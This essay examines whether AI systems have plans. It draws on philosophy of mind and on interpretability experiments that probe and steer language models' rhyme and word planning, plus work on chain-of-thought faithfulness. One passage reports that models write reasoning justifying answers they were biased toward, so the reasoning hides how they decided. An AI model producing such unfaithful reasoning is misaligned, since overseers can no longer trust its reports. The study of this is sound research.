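Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in something between fitting a rule and being guided by it. They held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, even though they cannot state it and another grammar would allow the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what could count as evidence for it. One grammar might divide the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is real would not help, because linguists do not yet know what the question means. He thought that if unconscious guidance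 means anything, it must show up in some observable disposition besides accepting the right sentences, such as a readiness to make some inferences and not others.

An account of plans also needs this middle ground. Being able to state a plan seems to be the wrong requirement, since a robot without speech might have a plan, and Block's machine would type one out whenever anyone asked.

### Ten names and ten predicates

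Gareth Evans proposed a way to get evidence of this kind in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) explains and criticizes the proposal. Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so the language has a hundred sentences. If a is a name for John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

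One theory of this language just lists the meaning of each of the hundred sentences. Another has twenty-one axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for what it means to join a name to a predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so in Quine's terms both fit anyone who speaks the language.

Evans held that there could still be a fact about which theory describes a particular speaker. He took a disposition to be an underlying state that causes the behavior, not just the truth of a conditional about what the person would do. A speaker described by the list has a hundred such states, while a speaker described by the twenty-one axioms has twenty, one for each word. Her response to any sentence involves two of those twenty states, and each state is involved in her responses to ten sentences.

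These two kinds of speaker would learn and forget differently. Ten well-chosen sentences, such as Fa, Gb and Hc, can include all twenty words. Someone with a state for each word could work out the words' meanings from those ten sentences, provided she knew which part was the name, and would then understand the other ninety without having heard them. Someone with a hundred separate states would understand only the ten and have ninety left to learn. If an illness destroyed the first speaker's state for the name a, she would no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing it. If it destroyed her states for both a and F, she would lose nineteen sentences, because Fa contains both words. The speaker with separate states could lose Fa and still understand all the rest.

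Martin Davies developed this into a general requirement, known as the mirror constraint, that the causal structure inside the speaker must mirror the logical structure of the theory. Where the theory derives ten meanings from a single axiom, a single state must help to cause all ten corresponding abilities. Davies considered revision as well as learning and loss. Suppose a speaker discovers that the name "a" actually refers to Harry. If one state underlies her understanding of all ten sentences containing it, she will then take all ten to be about Harry.

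Wright objected that evidence of this kind gives no reason to prefer the twenty-one axioms to the list of a hundred meanings. Someone could keep the list and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains the name *a*. That would account for the learning and the loss without mentioning what *a* stands for. He also noticed that Evans has twenty states for twenty-one axioms, so no separate state corresponds to the axiom about joining names to predicates.

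The first of these objections matters for plans because, even if many of a system's responses have a common cause, that cause may not have a content, such as leaving at noon. Revision partly answers the objection, since the easiest way to predict all ten changes is to suppose that the state used to concern John and now concerns Harry.

### Two delivery robots

An invented example shows how the test would apply to plans. Two robots deliver parcels to the mail room of a large building with a hundred junctions between its corridors. Both robots turn the same way at every junction, so someone who followed them all day would see no difference. One, the table robot, stores a table with an entry for each junction, such as "junction 37: left". The other, the goal robot, stores a single destination, the mail room, and works out each turn from a floor plan.

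An engineer now opens both robots and tries to cancel the delivery. In the goal robot, she deletes the destination, and it can no longer determine which way to turn at any junction. The table robot has no single item she can delete to cancel the delivery. If she removes the entry for junction 37, the robot gets stuck there but works as usual at the other ninety-nine. If the mail room moves to another floor, she can redirect the goal robot by changing its destination, but she has to correct the table robot's entries junction by junction.

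A common cause is not enough to pass this test, because removing the battery would stop all the turns in either robot. If the engineer changes the stored destination from "mail room" to "kitchen", however, the robot's turns change so that they all lead to the kitchen, which no adjustment to a battery could achieve.

So far, an observer could also tell the two robots apart by their behavior. If someone canceled the delivery by radio, the goal robot would stop, but the table robot has no entry for that message. Suppose the engineer expands the table to cover every history, or every sequence of junctions and messages the robot could have encountered. With a hundred possible inputs at each step, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, histories of just twenty steps. The table robot now stops when told that the delivery is canceled, and it heads for the kitchen when told that the kitchen needs the parcel. It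 responds to anything its sensors can detect exactly as the goal robot does.

The remaining difference is in how the responses depend on parts of the machine, and it is less clear-cut than it looks. The table robot has to keep track of its place in the table, and that record is a single state too. If the engineer changed the record to the place the robot would have reached after a message about the kitchen, all its later turns would lead to the kitchen. But each of those turns would still come from a separate entry, which she could alter without affecting the others. They lead to the same room only because whoever filled in the table made them agree, whereas the goal robot's turns agree because they all depend on the same stored destination.

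If a plan is the common cause of many tendencies, then only the goal robot has a plan, and two systems can behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them is planning. Schwitzgebel would say that it doesn't matter how many causes the tendencies have. A dispositionalist could also count the effects of the engineer's changes among the robots' dispositions, in which case the robots never had the same dispositions.

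Whichever view is right, the difference between the robots is in the robots and doesn't depend on who is looking at them. It also supports predictions, though only about what happens when something breaks or when someone changes a part. A person who just wants to know where an undamaged robot will go next can ignore it. For someone who has to redirect the robot by altering its insides, it is the difference between changing one item and changing an astronomical number of them. (In a brain, the count would be less certain. Wright complained that Evans never explained when two states of a brain are really one.)

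The test does not separate plans from everything else, because a thermostat passes it. The dial is a single state, and turning it from 18 degrees to 20 changes the thermostat's response at every temperature in between. Evans gave a reason to require more than this test does. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid that food, and we might say that it believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief could do many other things with it. She might keep her family away from the food, take a little every day to build up resistance, or eat just enough to fall ill and get out of an obligation. Evans thought that the rat has only a disposition, because its "belief" serves a single purpose.

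Wright similarly holds that an intention differs from a mere disposition because people can make misguided attempts to fulfill it, think of several ways to fulfill it, and change course. The goal robot has a little of this flexibility, since it can set off the wrong way if its floor plan is out of date. But it uses its destination only to choose turns. To play the role Bratman describes, the destination would also have to make the robot refuse a job at the other end of the building and charge its battery before setting out.

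### Why capable agents contain a model of the world

The goal robot also has a floor plan, which many people would regard as a sign of planning. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain something similar, which they call a world model. Researchers use that term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it specifically for an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that an action taken in one state of the environment will lead to another given state.

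The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent always has at least two possible actions. It also assumes that the transition probabilities do not change over time and that the agent can observe the state fully. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

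The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot pushes it, and an experimenter wants to infer that number from the robot's choices. She gives the robot the goal of pushing the door a hundred times, with two ways to succeed. If it starts by turning left, the door must open at most r times. If it starts by turning right, the door must open more than r times. A competent robot turns right when r is 10 and left when r is 95. An ideal robot switches when r is close to 70, which reveals the probability. A less competent robot may switch somewhat earlier or later, so the estimate is rougher.

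By the theorem, the error of the estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For the door, with n = 101 and a perfect agent, this bound is about 0.065. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, the bound is about 0.092. The bound shrinks as n grows, so an agent pursuing longer goals must have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that no such estimate is possible for an agent that is good only at goals it must achieve with its next step.

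They also tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with twenty states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to partly observable environments and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. His version requires competence at far fewer goals.

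An agent can have a world model without having a plan. A map of a building shows where each corridor leads but not where to go, and a robot could use the same map to reach the kitchen or the mail room. In the theorem, the experimenter supplies the goal, so even an agent with a perfect model might not have adopted any goal of its own.

The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their method relies only on which actions the agent takes, so it cannot distinguish an agent that works out its actions from one that looks them up. If the engineer gave the table robot entries for enough different goals, an observer could reconstruct the building's floor plan from the robot's turns, although the robot never consults one.

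## Experiments that look for plans inside language models

The engineer could tell the two delivery robots apart because she knew where the goal robot stored its destination. But nobody designed a place for a language model to store plans. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out what its internal states do.

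The best-known search for a plan in these states concerned a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that states representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which does not rhyme with anything in the first line, by inserting a state for that word.

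Suppressing "rabbit" also removed "like a starving", a phrase that fits before "rabbit" but not before "habit". So a single state affected several words, much as the stored destination affected all of the goal robot's turns. However, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, whose internals outsiders cannot examine. Several groups have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download.

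### Reading a state and changing it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises it through dozens of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into those of later ones. Information about an upcoming rhyme could therefore be in the hidden state of the first line's last word, the line break, or any word after that.

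One way to look for a plan is probing. Researchers train a much simpler model (the probe) to predict something, such as the word that will end the next line, from the language model's hidden state. If the probe succeeds on couplets it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information about that word.

Even if a probe can predict a language model's future tokens, the model may not use the information that the probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. Similarly, the man at his desk might have forgotten that there is a train timetable in his coat, but someone who searched the coat could still work out when his train leaves.

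To find out whether he uses the timetable, one could swap it for a different one and see whether he leaves at a different time. Researchers can make similar causal interventions in a language model by setting part of a hidden state to zero (ablation), adding numbers that push it in a chosen direction (steering), or replacing it with the hidden state from another text (patching). If the output changes as the new content would suggest, the model can use information in that place.

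Interventions can also mislead, because they can put a model into a condition it never enters by itself. Ma and Rui acknowledge in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that a state they patch in might influence the output only because they inserted it. Suppressing a state that was already active, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", gives better evidence that the model was using it. Even then, too strong an intervention can turn the output into nonsense, which provides little evidence about plans.

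### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, their term for planning that the model does not write down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to prepare for that word in the text before it (backward planning).

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why they want both. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model would probably have written "is" anyway, since "is" fits any capital, so nothing suggests it was working toward "Austin".

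To test a case in which the earlier word does depend on the later one, they used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so if a model writes "an" at the right times, that choice must somehow depend on the noun that follows. They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but the two smallest also wrote "a" every time "an" was correct. The middle-sized models did better with increasing size, and the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it.

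In a related task, models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They had the information needed to choose the right verb, but it did not affect their choice.

Hanna and Ameisen then used auxiliary networks called transcoders to break the models' internal activity into features that each respond to roughly one concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved models that had failed to produce it. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because models write "a" by default. Boosting random features did not help.

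When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" feature while holding all the other features fixed, its effect on "an" was much weaker. A good part of the effect therefore normally passes through other features that concern which article to write, which is evidence against the feature simply pushing the model toward "an" directly, without anything that deserves to be called planning. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog", where they found the same kind of mechanism.

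This meets their definition of backward planning, over a distance of one word. The results on couplets were weak. The larger Qwen-3 models wrote most of the second line with little sign of preparation. Near the end of that line, features that track line endings in verse became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieved the sound it had to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed not to follow a procedure like this.

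Hanna and Ameisen could still change the rhyme in advance. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent for the 14B model, showing that they planned forward. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the lines a model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to end with it. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line.

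There were some short-range exceptions. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active slightly early in the larger models, in time for them to write "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models continuing simple stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui asked more narrowly at which token a model keeps the information that determines its rhyme. They studied fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70B parameters.

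In the largest model of each family, their probes detected rhyme information much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage appeared at every size and grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The probing results alone might suggest that all three families come to plan their rhymes as they get bigger.

Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While a model processed the first, they replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding one from the second, then counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the hidden state at the line break redirected the rhyme at a rate of up to 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78, from five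 pairs of lines with twenty samples each). In the other thirteen models, the same replacement had almost no effect.

Gemma-3-27B seems to move information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break partway through its 62 layers. In the early layers, changing the state at the word "fright" redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stops working and changes at the line break begin to work. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. When they altered only what those heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the rate was still 0.57.

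The other models draw on the rhyme word itself throughout the second line. This does not show that they lack plans. A poet who can look back at her first line may or may not have decided how her second will end. A model could also keep a plan for the second line in the hidden state of the rhyme word rather than at the line break.

Patching the rhyme word also cannot show whether the model has a plan. In the early layers, it amounts to making the model read "fear" where the text has "fright", and any system that can rhyme would then rhyme with "fear", whether or not it had a plan. Detecting a plan requires checking whether the rest of the second line changes to suit the new ending.

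Maar and colleagues tested for this in 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over many lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then enlarged the difference slightly and added it to the hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

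To test whether the wording of such lines leads up to the final word, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing ending. For example, they measured how often a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" chose a word that rhymes with "brick". All 23 models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, and they did so about as often for lines written under steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is present from 1B parameters up, though weaker in small models. They agree with Ma and Rui about the line break, since steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

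### How much depends on the definition

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a stricter test on Gemma-2-2B. To pass, a feature had to represent a later word, and suppressing it had to change the next token, change something in between, and remove the later word. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model was improvising.

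The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python programmers write as `key=lambda x: x[1]`. Just before the model wrote the comma that precedes this expression, features for the "1" near the expression's end were already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

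| Study | What counts as planning | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes that word and also causes preparation for it | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Clear for "a" and "an" at 14B, little in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing a hidden state at a given place redirects the rhyme | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B |
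| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the ending, and the words before it make that ending more likely | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Present in all, weaker in small ones |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a later word changes the next token and one in between, and removes the later word | Gemma-2-2B | Absent in the carrot couplet, sometimes present in code |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these definitions. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "in a golden" prepares for "light". In Gemma2 9B, they found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affected the output toward the end of the line. That fits the short-range preparation that Hanna and Ameisen saw in the larger Qwen-3 models. The two groups also measured the choice of article differently. Maar and colleagues looked for a shift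 in how often a model wrote "an" after steering. A model could show that shift and still choose the wrong article most of the time.

Some differences between models would remain under any single definition of planning. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B approached the rhyme differently when given the same carrot prompt. How far ahead a model prepares is a fact about the model, but whoever needs a cutoff must choose how far counts as planning, just as they would choose how fast a thermostat must respond to count as quick.

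All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen say that Qwen-3 models up to 14B struggle with complex planning tasks, so they could not study planning in such tasks. They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next word even after a model has predicted the wrong one. Reinforcement learning might encourage it more, because the model has to continue from its own earlier outputs. So failing to find a plan in a 14B model is poor evidence that a stronger model has none. But size alone does not reliably predict the mechanism, since the largest model that Ma and Rui tested showed no handoff to the line break.

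### Plans in writing

Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, often start a job by writing a list of steps. The list stays in the text that the model reads before each action, so anyone can find it without a transcoder and edit it.

But the agent has a plan in Bratman's sense only if the list guides what it does. Suppose an agent has written that it will reproduce a bug, fix the date parser and update the documentation. An engineer then changes "date parser" to "currency parser" without telling the agent. If the agent goes to work on the currency parser, the list was guiding it. If it fixes the date parser, it may have been guided by the original bug report instead. It may also have read the altered step, noticed that it made no sense and corrected it, which would be closer to reconsidering a plan than to ignoring one.

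The closest experiments concern the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) replaced individual sentences in written solutions to mathematics problems with ones that meant something else, let the model continue many times from each version, and compared the final answers. The sentences with the most influence were typically those that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The models sometimes relied heavily on the written reasoning and sometimes mostly ignored it, depending on the task. Neither experiment tested an agent's list of steps over a long job, where the agent has more time to drift away from it.

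Written reasoning can also result from a decision that the text does not mention. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models toward wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Maar and colleagues take this to mean that the model must have had the answer before it wrote the reasoning that led up to it. If so, the model was following a plan other than the one it wrote out.

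In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both the behavior and the internals of an agent that reasons in writing before each move. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to get around walls to reach a goal on a grid of up to 15 by 15 squares.

The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in almost every run, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of them, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Judging by behavior alone, the agent might have been pursuing the goal while also being drawn to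 keys, or it might have learned that keys in such puzzles usually matter.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's hidden states, along with sequences of several moves it was going to make. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that were mistakes on the real grid may have made sense on the map. The hidden states held more information about moves further ahead before the model wrote its reasoning, and more about the next move afterward. This may be because the longer plan was then stored in the written reasoning. Probing alone doesn't show that the agent was following the sequences. To show that, someone would have to change one and see whether the agent took the new route.

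### Rabbit, habit and commitment

None of these researchers set out to test for intentions in Bratman's sense. Goldstein and Levinstein consider beliefs, desires and intentions together in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, but the philosopher Iwan Williams has compared what researchers find inside language models with intentions specifically. He explains his assessment in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*).

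Williams looks for five features of intentions, several of which he takes from Bratman: they direct behavior, can concern the distant future, can be abstract (such as an intention to get a well-paid job), involve commitment, and play a role in planning.

He considers two candidates, the kind of output feature that Lindsey and colleagues found for "rabbit" and the function vector, which Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, up", it will probably continue with "down". Todd and colleagues extracted a compact internal representation of the task of finding opposites. When they inserted it while a model was processing the word "common" with no examples, the model answered "rare".

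Williams calls the result a mixed bag. Both candidates seem to direct what the model does, though he has doubts about whether that is their function or only a side effect of training a model to predict text. He thinks the case for distance in time and for abstraction is fairly strong, although a rhyme word a few tokens away is not much of a distant future. On abstraction, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a reason for caution. They found that the function vectors for a single concept were almost unrelated when they extracted one from open-ended questions and another from multiple-choice questions. A representation of "find the opposite" that depends on the format of the question is less abstract than it looked. (They also identified other vectors that were more stable.)

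He also considers the evidence for planning fairly strong, with some caveats. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for producing a rhyme activates features for particular rhyming words, which resembles the way adopting an end requires choosing means. But the features constrain one another only partly. Ruth's plan to drive to her meeting rules out lending out the car, but a feature for one rhyme doesn't rule out the others.

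The candidates do worst on commitment. At the end of the line about the carrot, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active, and both influence what the model writes next. When the model reaches the last word of the next line, it assigns a probability to each possible token, and one is drawn at random. Over repeated attempts, it may end most lines with "rabbit" and a few with "habit". Williams says that an intention would settle which word the model writes, whereas these features only make some words more likely.

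This makes the model look like Bratman's video-game player, who aims at both targets without intending to hit either.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people keep fallbacks. A good planner knows that things go wrong, so she carries out plan A in a way that leaves a good plan B open. Plan B affects how she carries out plan A, even though she is committed to plan A. By the same reasoning, a model could be committed to one rhyme and still let another influence the line. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that language models keep information about correct continuations that they do not use. One would expect this if the models kept fallbacks, but also if they never settled on anything.

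The reply shows that the influence of a second option does not rule out commitment, but it does less to show that the model is committed to the first. If Ruth keeps a train timetable in her bag in case the car won't start, she has still decided to drive, and she will take the car unless something goes wrong. But a random draw can lead the model to use its second rhyme even when nothing has gone wrong with the first.

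On the other hand, a model may become committed as it writes. After "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" fits and "habit" hardly does. The model can't take those words back, so "habit" is no longer a good alternative, whatever features are still active. That would be a kind of commitment the model's own output helps to produce, somewhat as announcing a decision makes it harder to reverse. A fallback in Friedman and Duede's sense would require a line that could still end well in more than one way.

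Friedman and Duede argue more broadly that researchers cannot identify attitudes by examining representations in isolation and should start from how a system behaves across many situations. This seems right for commitment. An intention resists reconsideration, which researchers can observe only when the agent has some reason to reconsider. The couplet experiments give the model no such reason. A better test would let a model settle on an ending, offer it a slightly better one halfway through the line, and then give another model a serious reason to abandon its ending. A committed planner should usually ignore the small improvement but act on the serious reason. Researchers would still need to examine the model's internals to find out whether the original choice caused this behavior.

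## Whether an AI system's plans are a matter of fact or interpretation

Suppose an experimenter saw a model keep to its chosen ending when a slightly better one came along, and drop it for a serious reason. Someone could still say that calling this a plan is only one way of looking at it. The argument for that view runs as follows:

1. To have a plan is to show a certain pattern of behavior.
2. Descriptions with plans and descriptions without them fit an AI system's behavior equally well.
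3. Nothing else could make one of these descriptions correct.
4. So there is no fact, apart from someone's interpretation, about whether the system has plans.

Suppose Maya asks her company's AI assistant to organize a conference. Over the next three hours, it settles on June 12, books a hall for that day, writes to speakers, and turns down a caterer who is free only in July. Does the assistant plan to hold the conference on June 12?

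### Whether a plan is only a pattern

Interpretivists accept the first premise, or something close to it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) sets out a version of interpretivism on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A good explanation gives predictions that are accurate, cover many kinds of circumstances, and are easy to work out. It can be weaker in one of these respects if it is strong in the others. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but predicts little, because we can tell when apples want to fall only by watching them fall. If a woman wants coffee, however, we can predict that she will buy a cup, will stop after a few, and may want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out from atomic physics.

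One can ascribe plans on the basis of behavior without accepting this premise. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions, and reason from one state to the next. Something that keeps answering correctly probably knows things, and something that acts probably has intentions. But they treat behavior as evidence of these states, not as what the states consist in. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, they say, Block's example of a machine that looks up its replies shows only that sensible talk could mislead us. On this view, there is a fact about whether Maya's assistant has a plan, just as there is a fact about whether Jones committed the murder.

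Cappelen and Dever support this with our record of telling minds from mindless things, which they consider nearly perfect. Nobody thinks the sidewalk has beliefs, for example. But that record may be a poor guide to language models, which learn from human writing full of the signs by which people recognize one another's plans. A birdwatcher who never mistakes a log for a duck can still be fooled by a decoy carved to have the features she looks for. Cappelen and Dever would ask a doubter to name something that chatbots lack and to show that the lack matters. For plans, one candidate is a single state that produces all the tendencies involved. Researchers can investigate whether a given system has such a state.

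The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids taking a side. He credits language models with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivists define belief this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, which leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him calling such states "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape.

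By analogy, a system has a quasi-plan if its behavior can be interpreted as carrying out a plan. Maya's assistant has one, and the weaker word serves her almost as well, since she can still count on the assistant to protect June 12. But the two delivery robots that behaved alike in every situation also had the same quasi-plan, although an engineer could redirect only one of them by changing a single stored destination. So knowing a system's quasi-plan isn't enough to predict the effects of altering its internals. It also leaves open whether the system has the kind of state that planning expressivists consider a judgment about what to do.

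DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks interpretivism ascribes far too much. One can tell a coherent story in which a robot vacuum wants to clean the apartment, but in DeVita's view the story does not describe what happens in the machine. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue may have been processing data about positions instead of pondering its moves. Words like "want" usually refer to the psychological states of living things, so when they are used for machines, people may assume that machines have those states too. DeVita finds quasi-attitudes "hollow" because they are psychological in name only and could distract us from internal states that are rich but unlike ours.

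The worry about distraction seems right, but the contrast between crunching and pondering is less convincing. Cappelen and Dever point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. Similarly, a machine that crunches data might, in doing so, also be pondering.

DeVita would replace attitudes with diagrams that use no psychological terms. One diagram, meant to capture something like knowledge, shows a query going to a store of information and an output coming back. Adding a degree of certainty gives something like belief, and ranking the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal gives something like desire. But the diagram for knowledge is as easy to satisfy as the definition of a quasi-belief. Block's machine fits it too, because it takes a query, consults a store and returns an output.

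### Descriptions that leave plans out

A description of a system can leave out plans that the system has. A complete physical account of the man at his desk would predict that he leaves at noon without using the word "plan", but nobody would conclude that he had no plan. Similarly, Maya's assistant computes probabilities for the next word and may also have a plan.

The argument therefore needs a description that denies the plan and still predicts equally well. But if a plan is a pattern in behavior, anyone who denies the plan is denying the pattern, and should not expect the assistant to turn down the July caterer. So there is a tension between the first two premises. They can both be true only if the pattern is too faint or patchy to make much difference to anyone's predictions. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does supply rival descriptions that fit perfectly, but these mainly raise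 doubts about which goals a system has.)

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others have made one serious attempt to describe language models without attributing intentions to them. They propose that the models, like libraries and photocopiers, pass on what people have written without believing or intending anything.

Lederman and Mahowald first defend this idea against the objection that models write new sentences. They imagine a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence for other names in its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has thought of it before, because its words and structure both come from human writing.

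New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and list some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. In their second case, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the picture's parts, and then describes it using those names. Nobody could have named the parts earlier, because the picture did not exist.

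On a standard theory, which the philosopher Saul Kripke defended, anyone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If language models have intentions, this theory covers the new names. If they don't, the intention must come from a person, or else the theory is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **People who rated the model's answers during training.** Models without this training can probably produce such names too.
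- **The model's creators.** One team might build a model only to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred to anything.
- **The user.** The prompt could have come from a random generator, in which case no user intended anything.
- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising source, but it threatens to make too many things meaningful. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

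This is some reason to prefer the description with intentions. But *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, so what they write means nothing, even though readers can gain knowledge from it. Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right, intending to call one part of a drawing by a certain name involves much less than planning a conference.

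Fictionalists about chatbots also hold that the outputs have no literal meaning. They think talking with a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop and its outputs have meaning. People can learn about a prop from make-believe. If you say that Italy is a boot and that a town is on the heel, your listener knows where to look on the map. Likewise, Maya could learn what the assistant will do from "the assistant plans to hold the conference on June 12," even if that sentence is true only in the game.

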